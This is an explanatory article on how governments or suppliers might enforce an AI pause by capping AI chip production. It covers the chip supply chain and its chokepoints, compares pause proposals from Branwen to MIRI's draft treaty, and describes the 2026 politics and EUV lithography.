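# Limiting Chip Production as a Way to Enforce an AI Pause

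## What an AI pause is and how AI chips are made

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in building more capable frontier AI systems (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Supporters generally fear that such systems could cause catastrophic harm before anyone knows how to make them safe. A pause could come from a treaty, a national law or a promise among companies, but in each case a developer that continued while the others stopped would get ahead. One proposed way to address this is a production limit, in which governments or suppliers cap or stop production of AI chips, or of the machines, memory or packaging they need, to slow AI. The most advanced AI chips depend on a few firms in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a few governments could in principle impose such a limit without the consent of the rest of the world.

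### Why enforcement targets chips

Developers build AI models out of algorithms, data and compute, the computing power used to train and run the models. Algorithms and data can be sent across a border in seconds, and a government that seizes one copy cannot know how many others exist. Compute, however, comes from physical AI chips, which are processors built for AI work in data centers, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a primer from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, gives the release price of Nvidia's flagship chip as $34,000 in 2022, up from $5,700 in 2016. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of them. A hundred thousand chips at the 2022 price would cost $3.4 billion and draw about 100 megawatts,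 before counting cooling and other overheads.

Chips differ a lot in power, so analysts add them up in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database converts each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications on paper, which real performance can fall short of, but it is good enough to show the scale involved. By Epoch AI's count, the world's largest AI data center had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025.

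The clearest case for monitoring chips is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk from AI. The report examines how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance with an agreement, and concludes that inspectors should track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centers. Secret sites may be hard to find, and distributed training, which spreads one training run over many places, lets several modest data centers act as one large one. But the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Under the proposed scheme, inspectors would locate the chips at some starting date, by visiting data centers or monitoring the factories, and then monitor them with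 cameras or with mechanisms on the chips themselves.

A production limit acts before chips are made, and chips that are never made don't have to be inspected. This is much of its appeal to people who doubt that rival states would let inspectors in. But a limit doesn't affect the chips already in place, which numbered roughly 20 million from the five largest designers by late 2025.

Controlling chips is an imperfect way to enforce a pause, though. Chips are physical objects, but they can still be hard to trace. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, despite American export controls. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Scher and Thiergart also count algorithmic progress among the core difficulties for any scheme of this kind. As methods improve, the same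 AI capability takes less compute, so a fixed number of chips produces more capability every year.

### One chip, from design to data center

*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that advanced chips go through more than 1,000 production steps in numerous countries. Of these steps, this section covers only those where the money and bottlenecks are concentrated.

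American companies dominate chip design, the first step in making AI chips. Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold by late 2025 and for over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google was second by volume, ahead of Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. Google draws up the high-level architecture of its TPU, while Broadcom, another American firm, does the physical design and places the manufacturing orders (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). Amazon uses Marvell and Alchip as outside design partners. All of these companies rely on specialized design software, which Khan counted among the inputs that China could get only from the United States and its allies.

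Chipmakers use lithography to turn a design into a physical chip. A lithography machine projects a pattern of light onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating, other tools etch the pattern in and lay down new material, and the cycle repeats for each layer. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which prints the finest features, and older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV). ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that makes EUV machines, and Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* puts its share of the whole lithography market at about 83%. In 2025 it shipped only 48 EUV systems, along with 131 immersion machines, its most advanced DUV type, which still print most of the layers on every advanced chip. ASML is also the largest maker of chip equipment overall. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* lists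 the rest of the top five as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan.

The customers for these machines include foundries, companies that make chips designed by others. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to one foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes many copies of a processor on each silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Counterpoint Research, a market analysis firm, puts TSMC's share of the foundry market at 75% in the third quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung of South Korea with 6%, SMIC of China with 5%, UMC of Taiwan with 4% and the American firm GlobalFoundries with 3%. These shares cover every sort of chip, including cheap ones for cars and appliances, so they understate TSMC's position in AI. The processors in current AI chips come from the manufacturing generations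 that the industry labels 5 nm and 3 nm, and TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for both, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Most of TSMC's plants are in Taiwan, though it is investing heavily in Arizona and building in Japan and Germany.

Ordinary memory can't supply data as fast as an AI chip's processor can use it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and sits right next to the processor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that HBM made up about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, up from roughly half at the start of 2024. Three companies make nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix of South Korea took 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron of the United States 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market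 Share* (2026). Samsung may have since passed SK Hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein that Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter was $8.7 billion, against $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Bernstein inferred those numbers from South Korean export statistics, so they are rough.

The memory makers ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor dies and memory stacks in one unit. TSMC's main method, called CoWoS, sets them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring that carries far more connections than conventional packaging can. As chips have grown and taken on more memory, a single sheet of silicon has run into physical limits, so TSMC is moving customers to CoWoS-L, a version that embeds small silicon bridges in the interposer. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology research firm, forecasts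 in *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) that 26 million high-end AI chips for cloud data centers will ship in 2027, 85.8% of them in TSMC packaging. ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States are also adding packaging capacity.

After packaging, a chip must be built into a server before anyone can train a model on it. Server makers mount chips on boards with ordinary processors, networking and cooling, and increasingly deliver whole racks. Three Taiwanese manufacturers do much of this work for AI. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn, Wistron, Quanta to sustain trillion-dollar revenue on AI server in 2026* reports that each took in more than NT$1 trillion (about $32 billion) in 2025. Well-known brands also sell servers. Dell led the server market in the second quarter of 2026 with 13.4% of revenue, ahead of Supermicro with 6.1% and Lenovo with 5.1%, according to Stolarski, Seminara and Fernandez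 (2026) of the research firm IDC. These figures cover all servers, so shares of AI servers alone may differ.

The racks go into data centers, where ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, with Google alone owning about a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad. A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, uses customs records to work out which country chips ended up in, whoever owns them. It puts the share since 2022 at 72% for the United States and about 10% for China, including the chips that China makes itself.

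### Which steps are chokepoints

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that the product cannot do without and that depends on one or a few suppliers whom buyers cannot soon replace. Khan used the word more narrowly, for inputs that advanced chips require and that only the United States and its allies could supply, because he was studying how to keep China dependent on imports. For a pause, the number of suppliers matters more than which countries they are aligned with.

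Chip design would be a poor place to limit production, even though Nvidia has a larger share of AI computing capacity than SK Hynix has of HBM. If Nvidia stopped, Google, Amazon and AMD, which have working chips of their own, would probably take over much of the factory capacity it left idle. Server assembly is even less promising, because the market leader has a 13.4% share and many firms know how to do the work.

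Only one company sells EUV lithography machines, and no other company makes a machine that could replace them. Fabrication is nearly as concentrated. Samsung also offers leading-edge manufacturing, but Counterpoint Research notes that it still has to improve the yield of its newest process, the proportion of chips that work, to win advanced orders. Samsung would therefore need time and a good deal of engineering to become a practical substitute for TSMC.

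The case for limiting memory holds only if the three suppliers are treated as a single group. Buyers can switch between them to some extent, and Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21% to 33% in a single quarter of 2026. A limit on SK Hynix alone would therefore send buyers to its rivals, although all three were effectively sold out when Epoch AI surveyed the market in May 2026. The obvious alternative to the three is CXMT, a Chinese company that had 10% of the market for ordinary memory chips in the second quarter of 2026 but does not appear in Counterpoint Research's HBM ranking.

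Packaging looks like the weakest of the four on the substitute test. It was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, but the shortage eased within the year as TSMC added capacity. Rivals are also closer here. TrendForce's *Intel EMIB-T Push Gains Momentum as TSMC CoWoS Crunch Drives Spillover* (2026) describes some orders moving to Intel's operations in Malaysia because TSMC's lines were fully booked. *台積CoWoS-L產能吃緊 Intel EMIB-T能否搶走AI封裝訂單？* (蘇, 2026) reports that TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, still expects TSMC's CoWoS-L to remain the main packaging method for AI chips through 2028 because of its maturity and yield. That forecast assumes TSMC keeps taking AI orders. If it had to refuse them, its customers would have a far stronger reason to accept Intel's lower yields.

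Huawei is the best available evidence on whether AI developers need the usual chip suppliers, because American controls have forced it to build its Ascend chips through a separate supply chain. Until the controls tightened, though, that chain still relied on processor dies from TSMC and on imported HBM. You et al. estimate that Huawei produced about 800,000 chips in 2025, equivalent to 530,000 H100s. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The US Commerce Department's much lower figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025 may count only those made entirely inside China. A developer can evidently get AI chips outside the usual supply chain, but so far in much smaller numbers and with some of the usual suppliers' parts.

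Governments have used these chokepoints against particular countries, mostly China. A pause would also have to restrict the suppliers' best customers, most of which are American. Scher and Thiergart suggest that if the United States kept its lead through strong export controls and tight security, it could control frontier development through domestic regulation, at least for a while, without an international agreement. A production limit would extend that idea to the few governments with authority over ASML, TSMC and the memory makers. It is an open question whether limits on a few suppliers could replace an agreement among many states.

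## Proposals to slow AI by limiting chip production

People who want to slow AI have been interested in the chip supply chain for more than a decade, but they disagree about how many governments would have to act. Some believe the European Union, or even the Netherlands alone, could force a pause by restricting ASML. Others want an agreement led by the United States and China that would include controls on chip production. The proposals to restrict ASML are mostly short blog posts and opinion pieces, while the detailed designs, with legal text and procedures, all assume an agreement among many states.

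### Early arguments for regulating factories and ASML

The idea predates the current AI boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay with data mostly from the late 1990s to 2017, Gwern Branwen asks whether governments could slow the improvement of computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which has made computing steadily cheaper. Branwen's example is whole brain emulation, a hypothetical technology for copying a human brain into software, which some people regard as a danger to humanity. Emulation would take far more computing power than anyone had at the time, and providing it would require increasingly advanced chip factories, which states can regulate, penalize or destroy. Branwen concludes that global regulation of chip factories could delay emulation, and imagines a body like the UN Security Council imposing the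 rules.

Much of the essay defends the claim that chip production would stay concentrated even under pressure. By Branwen's figures, a new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $3 billion in 2007, and TSMC was planning one for more than $26 billion in 2015. Twenty companies could make chips of the 130 nm generation, but only five could make chips at 22 or 20 nm. Branwen argues that regulation would not push production out of the big factories and into many small ones, because economies of scale are too strong. Branwen adds that even if it did, small factories would make chips more expensive, which would slow progress. TSMC's dominance since then supports this part of the essay.

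Branwen expected AI designed from scratch to depend more on better algorithms than on better hardware, and so thought slower chips would make it more likely to arrive before brain emulation. But frontier AI turned out to need enormous amounts of hardware, and limiting chip production is now a proposal for slowing AI down.

Branwen's essay examines only whether slowing chip production is feasible, and takes the case for a slowdown as given rather than arguing for it. A limit would keep processing power expensive, which would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices, and Branwen pointed out that slower economic growth causes deaths.

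Critics thought the difficulty was mostly political. Any country that agreed to stop improving chips would put itself at a disadvantage, and the others would have a reason to continue. Critics also thought the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was a poor model because it let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons, which gave them a reason to enforce it, whereas a chip limit would require the leading producers to give something up. Defenders replied that far fewer countries acquired nuclear weapons than people had predicted, and that a leading-edge chip factory is harder to build than a bomb. These are good reasons to think few countries could defy a limit, but they don't explain why the leading producers would accept one.

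In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, the American policy columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022) made an argument about ASML in particular. He began by asking why founders of AI companies skip precautions that are routine elsewhere, even though they say their work could end in catastrophe. Operators of nuclear weapons computers, for example, must keep them physically disconnected from the internet. Yglesias blamed competition, because a careful company that accepted the inconvenience would be more likely to lose to a careless one. The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone.

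But an American rule wouldn't bind Chinese companies. Yglesias argued that a polluting factory that moves to China mostly pollutes Chinese rivers, whereas dangerous AI would threaten Americans wherever someone built it. He thought China could survive the loss of Western and Taiwanese chips because it had its own chipmakers. The exception was EUV lithography, which he described as necessary for all modern chip factories and which ASML had spent $9 billion and 17 years developing. He therefore saw ASML as the point of control that regulators had been missing.

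*Building the Pause Button*, a web page by PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause, reports that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC can make 7 nm AI chips with older DUV machines, although a large share of the chips don't work. This has weakened the claim that modern chips require EUV. A lead in lithography can therefore make AI chips scarcer and more expensive for a country without making them unobtainable.

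### Proposals for Europe to act alone

Because ASML is a European company, several writers have concluded that Europe could slow AI without waiting for the US or China. One proposal, from a forum for effective altruists (people who look for the most effective ways to do good), would have the EU allow ASML to service only compliant foundries, meaning those that let only compliant AI companies use their chips. The proposal addresses the usual objection to strict AI rules, that companies would move somewhere more permissive, because a company would need chips from a compliant foundry wherever it was based. It also doesn't require a treaty.

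A rule like this would require a lot of information, though. Foundries don't sell chips to AI developers, so TSMC would have to find out how buyers several sales down the chain were using its chips, and ASML or the EU would have to check TSMC's findings. Given the scale of chip smuggling into China, paperwork alone probably wouldn't be enough. Readers of the proposal also pointed out that the Dutch government, not the EU, licenses ASML's exports, that American rules reach many foreign products containing American parts, and that few officials in European capitals were thinking about AI in these terms.

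*The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* describes a blunter version in which the EU would halt exports of ASML's EUV machines and of the optics that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for them, with no exemption for compliant buyers. Foundries would keep running the machines they already had, so chip production would decline gradually as those machines needed maintenance and parts that only ASML could supply. The post doesn't estimate how long this would take. The ban on optics would probably matter mainly for spare parts, since Zeiss supplies ASML inside the EU and the ban on machines would already stop exports of the new optics installed in them.

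In 2026 the idea reached a wider audience through an opinion piece headlined "From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race is disastrous". It called for an EU export ban on ASML's machines to force a pause, and its opening listed carbon emissions and ecological collapse among the disasters AI could lead to. AInauten, an AI news aggregator, added a short critique in its summary, *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*. AInauten agreed that Europe has real leverage through EUV, but expected a ban to hurt European industry first and to speed up domestic chip programs in China and the United States.

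Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML’s Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn’t Give Europe Strategic Control* describes ASML as a real chokepoint that Europe "cannot wield freely".

*Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* (Boekestijn, 2026) proposes that the United States should get no more ASML machines unless Europe gets access to advanced American AI models, and that Europe should otherwise talk to China. Arend Jan Boekestijn, a Dutch commentator, objects to an American decision in June 2026 that, by his account, kept two advanced Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from the rest of the world. Like the safety proposals, his plan would have a European authority withhold lithography machines to influence American AI. But if it worked, more people would have frontier AI and the machines would start shipping again. Supporters of a pause would need to worry that if a government restricted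 ASML for safety reasons, a later government might lift the restrictions in exchange for something it wanted.

### Dismantling the supply chain

The AI researcher David Krueger calls for governments to systematically dismantle the compute supply chain, getting rid of both advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. This goes further than Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centers, which would leave chipmakers in business.

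Krueger's argument is partly about civil liberties. He thinks public debate presents a false choice between letting anyone use dangerous AI and having governments watch everyone to prevent it. If the chips didn't exist, governments would have much less to watch. He worries that without such a policy, governments will drift toward mass surveillance as dangerous AI gets cheaper, or will panic after a disaster and perhaps bomb data centers. Officials would still have to check that former chip engineers weren't secretly rebuilding the industry, but Krueger thinks this would be far less intrusive than mass surveillance.

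Krueger notes that the main parts of the chip supply chain are in the United States and places friendly to it (Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany), and that these governments could easily close the facilities if they wanted to. But he thinks the most durable approach would be a serious international commitment that lets countries check on each other. If the United States and China agreed, he thinks other countries might follow. Governments could buy out the companies involved and pay a premium to people who handed over unregistered chips.

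Krueger leaves unclear whether TSMC, which also makes processors for phones and laptops, would close or just stop making AI chips. He suggests that governments might also have to limit some older technology to make the policy robust, and that consumers would lose little apart from AI if AI hardware went back a decade. His view of the effect on consumers is probably too optimistic if TSMC's factories would close, since cars, phone networks and ordinary data centers all use its chips.

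*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* offers a narrower version. It is an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at every mental task) would kill everyone if built with anything like current methods. The supplement calls stopping the production of new AI chips "simple" because governments would need to monitor only a few key suppliers. Factories could keep making phone chips and other processors, with inspectors checking that they made nothing specialized for AI. Existing AI chips could keep running models like ChatGPT under supervision.

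Stopping production may be simple as an engineering matter, but the supplement also calls for governments to find existing data centers and restrict research on algorithms. It attributes AI progress to better chips, more chips running for longer, and better algorithms, so it proposes limits on all of these. It describes the ideas as a first draft by people who aren't experts in international law.

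### Production controls inside a treaty

PauseAI wants an international agreement because it doesn't expect any country to pause alone. It argues that a country that races ahead gets the benefits while everyone bears the risks, so a country that slows down alone gives up economic and military advantages and gains little safety. Its account of the chip supply chain covers many of the same firms as the ASML proposals and adds Japanese makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on wafers. PauseAI says that a pause button already exists in some ways, because ASML's machines reportedly have remote kill switches.

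PauseAI wants a licensing body to issue permits to companies using AI chips, but it doesn't ask governments to switch the machines off or cut chip production. Designers would have to install firmware, the basic software built into a chip, that allowed large-scale use only with a license. Governments would also record where AI chips are and invest in tamper-proof hardware. Chokepoints matter in this plan because governments can pressure a few companies to build in the controls, rather than to stop sales.

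Al Ramiah and Koopmanschap, working with PauseAI's Joep Meindertsma and others, developed the idea at greater length and added production limits in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). The paper proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would block training runs above a set amount of compute or subject them to closer scrutiny. It measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and discusses 10^25 FLOP as a possible starting limit.

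Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a scheme with technical, traceability and regulatory parts, and expect it to fail if any part is missing. Technical measures would build limits into the chips. Traceability measures would track chips and their buyers through a global registry. Regulatory measures would include export controls and production quotas, which would determine how much compute reaches the market and who can make or buy it. Most of these mechanisms come from Scher and Thiergart's earlier work on verification. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that a fixed limit would become outdated as algorithms improve, so they suggest that a panel of experts revise it regularly.

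The most complete legal text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit together on its Executive Council. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models in 2025, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better AI algorithms, chip designs and chipmaking methods.

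Article VI of the draft covers chip production, mainly so that inspectors can track every new AI chip from the factory until it is installed in a declared data center. Inspectors would monitor the manufacture of processor dies and HBM, then testing, packaging and assembly. Scher and colleagues suggest also monitoring key inputs such as EUV machines. They think inspectors could tell AI chips apart from phone chips by their large HBM capacity and their specialized components for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI. A factory making only phone chips would therefore see little disruption.

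The draft lets production continue by default, but paragraph 2 would halt it at any facility that inspectors can't track, until the coalition's technical body is satisfied with the monitoring. This could give the coalition strong leverage, because a government that refused to let inspectors into a factory would lose the right to make AI chips there. Enforcement depends on the coalition's willingness to punish a government that ignored the halt, and the draft provides for measures from sanctions to active disruption of AI projects.

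Article VI would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment more tightly than sales of chips. Members could normally sell AI chips to each other as long as the technical body tracked the sale. The United States and China would both have to approve each transfer of equipment, after considering the risk that the buyer might divert it or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule on the grounds that AI chips last only a few years, while a country that built up a chip industry and then withdrew could keep making them for many years. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

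Only the last paragraph mentions a production cap, and it makes the cap optional. The Executive Council could limit the number of AI chips made each year, while allowing enough to replace old chips and modestly expand approved uses. The cap is meant to stop members from building up so much capacity that one of them could leave and quickly develop superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also describe a total ban on new AI chips as a fallback if monitoring and anti-smuggling measures prove infeasible, but they prefer monitored production because it preserves the benefits of existing AI.

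Scher and colleagues acknowledge the main argument for a tougher rule. If the coalition got rid of existing chips and the supply chain, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, giving the others plenty of time to respond. If chips were still running in data centers, the others could have much less warning. Scher and colleagues accept this risk because they are optimistic about verification, while Krueger puts more weight on making the hardware unavailable.

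Article VI has some precedents. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty allowed thirteen years of inspections at former missile factories, and Cold War export controls among Western countries covered semiconductors. Neither is quite like a cap on a fast-growing commercial industry. Taiwan is another difficulty, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but couldn't easily join a treaty led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues think Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections could be adapted for chips. Taiwan hasn't joined the NPT, but it treats the treaty's principles as binding and accepts inspections through a separate agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

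### How the proposals differ

The table compares the proposals that specify a control on chips or on the machines that make them.

| Proposal | Who gives the order | What it limits | Who could still buy or use chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Slowing Moore’s Law* | A global body | Chip factories and research into better chips | No exemptions set out |
| Forum proposal on ASML | The EU | Servicing of lithography machines | Foundries and AI companies that follow the rules |
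| *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* | The EU | Exports of EUV machines and Zeiss optics | No exemptions; existing machines keep running |
| Opinion piece summarized by AInauten | The EU | Exports of ASML's machines | No exemptions set out |
| Krueger | Governments, preferably by international commitment | AI chips and the factories that make them | Nobody, for advanced AI chips |
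| If Anyone Builds It | Many governments together | New AI chips | Owners of existing chips, under monitoring |
| PauseAI | An international agreement and a licensing body | Use of AI chips | Licensed users |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | A global regime | Chip output, exports and large training runs | Approved buyers, below the compute limit |
| Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the United States and China | Untracked production, with an optional annual cap | Members that accept monitoring |

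An unconditional export ban is the easiest to check. ASML ships a handful of EUV machines each month, and each is about the size of a school bus, so customs officers could verify the ban without learning anything about AI. Conditional limits burden buyers less and give them a reason to cooperate, but someone has to verify that buyers are meeting the conditions. The forum proposal would need much of the monitoring that the treaty drafts describe, although part of its appeal is that it seems to get AI companies to comply without a treaty.

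The proposals also differ in which companies they would affect. The three European proposals apply only to lithography. Scher and colleagues' proposal also covers processors, memory, packaging and assembly, which would make it harder for a country to get around the limit at one step. No proposal in the table relies on HBM alone.

PauseAI's case against acting alone is strongest when a country would be restricting its own AI developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An EU ban on EUV machines would instead slow American developers, whether or not their government agreed, and Europe has less of an AI lead to lose. But the ban would hardly affect China's chipmakers, which have never been able to buy EUV machines. Slowing TSMC and its American customers while SMIC carried on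 could narrow the gap between the United States and China, which would make it harder to win American support. The forum proposal could partly avoid this problem, because ASML also services the DUV machines that Chinese factories use, but the EU would have to be willing to restrict both countries.

Chips that are already installed are a problem for all the European proposals. Scher and colleagues argue that monitoring new chips isn't enough, even when they greatly outnumber old ones, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. An EU export ban might slow the growth of compute, but it couldn't stop a developer from training a more capable model on existing compute.

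### The politics of 2026

Calls for a slowdown became much more prominent in 2026, partly because they came from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September. Axios reported in December, in *AI leaders beg*, that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had backed the call.

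President Trump almost immediately rejected an executive's proposal to slow AI. Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that Trump said America had to stay ahead of China. At a BRICS summit in New Delhi that same weekend, President Xi Jinping promoted a China-led network for open-source AI in developing economies. The executive conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.

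Trump's reason would apply even more strongly to a production limit. A slowdown agreed among American companies would leave them with their chips, so they could speed up again if a Chinese rival got close. A cut in chip production would take longer to reverse, because foundries would have to order machines, hire staff and restart production lines. Supporters might reply that a commitment is more credible when it is hard to reverse. The difficulty would help persuade China that the United States had really stopped, but it would also give an American president a good reason to refuse.

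The company leaders weren't asking for a limit on chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training runs. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These measures would regulate the companies that train AI, not their chip suppliers. Amodei also opposes a general pause, and even his full plan would fall far short of the proposals to restrict ASML or TSMC.

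As of early December 2026, no government is known to have limited chip production for safety reasons. Existing controls are aimed mainly at China. In November, Reiners warned in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026) that ASML could face renewed American pressure to cut its sales to China. At the end of the month, the EU told Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). The dispute is about who may buy chipmaking machines and who decides, and neither side was proposing to reduce the total supply to slow AI.

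Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty didn't exist. They therefore propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures that governments might accept sooner. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly urges governments to begin tracking AI chips internationally even if they aren't yet convinced of the danger, because the chips will become harder to find as their number grows.

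## Lithography: what happens if ASML stops selling or servicing its machines

A government that wanted to use ASML to slow AI could order the company to stop selling new machines, to stop supplying parts and service for machines already in factories, or to disable those machines remotely. If ASML only stopped selling new machines, existing ones would keep running, and AI chip output could keep growing for a year or more. Stopping parts and service would probably cut output within months. Disabling the machines remotely would halt printing almost at once, if ASML can do it.

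### How an EUV machine works

The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how small the printed features can be. Engineers estimate the limit with the Rayleigh criterion, CD = k1 × λ / NA, where CD is the smallest feature a machine can print, λ is the wavelength, NA (numerical aperture) measures how much light the optics gather, and k1 reflects improvements in the optics and the process. The best DUV machines use 193 nm light and have an NA of 1.35. EUV machines use 13.5 nm light and have an NA of 0.33 on the standard (low-NA) models and 0.55 on the newest (high-NA) ones. If k1 is 0.3, the smallest features are about 43 nm with DUV, 12 nm with low-NA EUV and 7 nm with high-NA EUV. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with DUV by splitting a layer into several passes, but each pass adds cost and another chance of defects.

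No ordinary lamp or laser produces enough light at 13.5 nm, so ASML makes it from tin. A generator fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin per second through a vacuum chamber. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a second, much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off EUV light.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so EUV machines have to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. Even the best mirrors reflect only about 70% of the light. Less than 3% is left after ten reflections, so a machine with a weak light source would print too slowly to be worth buying. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its 2025 annual report, describes 25 years of engineering behind the 1,000-watt source the company demonstrated that year.

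Carl Zeiss polishes the mirrors until the remaining bumps are smaller than an atom. ASML bought about a quarter of Zeiss's semiconductor business in 2016, and PauseAI thinks it likely that no other company could produce these optics. The light source comes from an ASML division in San Diego that used to be the American firm Cymer, and Tech Policy Press adds that other critical precision parts come from the United States, Japan and Taiwan. ASML has about 900 suppliers of parts and modules, and outside suppliers account for roughly 80% of its bill of materials. (The total of 5,100 suppliers includes about 4,200 that provide things other than parts for its products.)

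A competitor would need all of this, along with software to keep everything aligned while the wafer moves. According to ASML, a temperature change of a thousandth of a degree can matter. Nikon and Canon of Japan still sell DUV machines but gave up on EUV. ASML introduced its current EUV platform in 2013 but did not ship the first system for high-volume manufacturing until 2018. It spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025 and has more than 16,000 people working in that area. The main challenge to its monopoly comes from Chinese attempts to build an EUV machine, but none has yet produced one that a chipmaker can buy.

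### How many machines there are

ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024 and 48 in 2025, four of which were high-NA. In July, ASML (2026) expected to make about 65 low-NA machines in 2026, planned to add 30% to that capacity for 2027, and was investigating another 30% for 2028. Its yearly sales from 2016 through 2025 add up to a little over 300 EUV machines. The table extends that total using the company's plans. It leaves out future high-NA machines, which are still few, and assumes that chipmakers retire no old machines.

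| Year | EUV machines sold or planned | Approximate total by year-end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 48 | 310 |
| 2026 | 65 | 375 |
| 2027 | 85 | 460 |
| 2028 | 110 | 570 |

ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that planned supply wouldn't fully meet demand in 2027 or 2028. Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026) reports that some customers are already interested in ordering for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second major campus in Eindhoven in September.

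PauseAI says a lithography machine costs $200 million, and high-NA models cost roughly twice that. At the end of 2025, ASML had an order backlog of €38.8 billion, and the investor news service Futunn attributes €25.5 billion of it to EUV. At €200 million per machine, the EUV orders would amount to about 125 machines, more than two and a half years of output at the 2025 rate. High-NA orders would lower that number.

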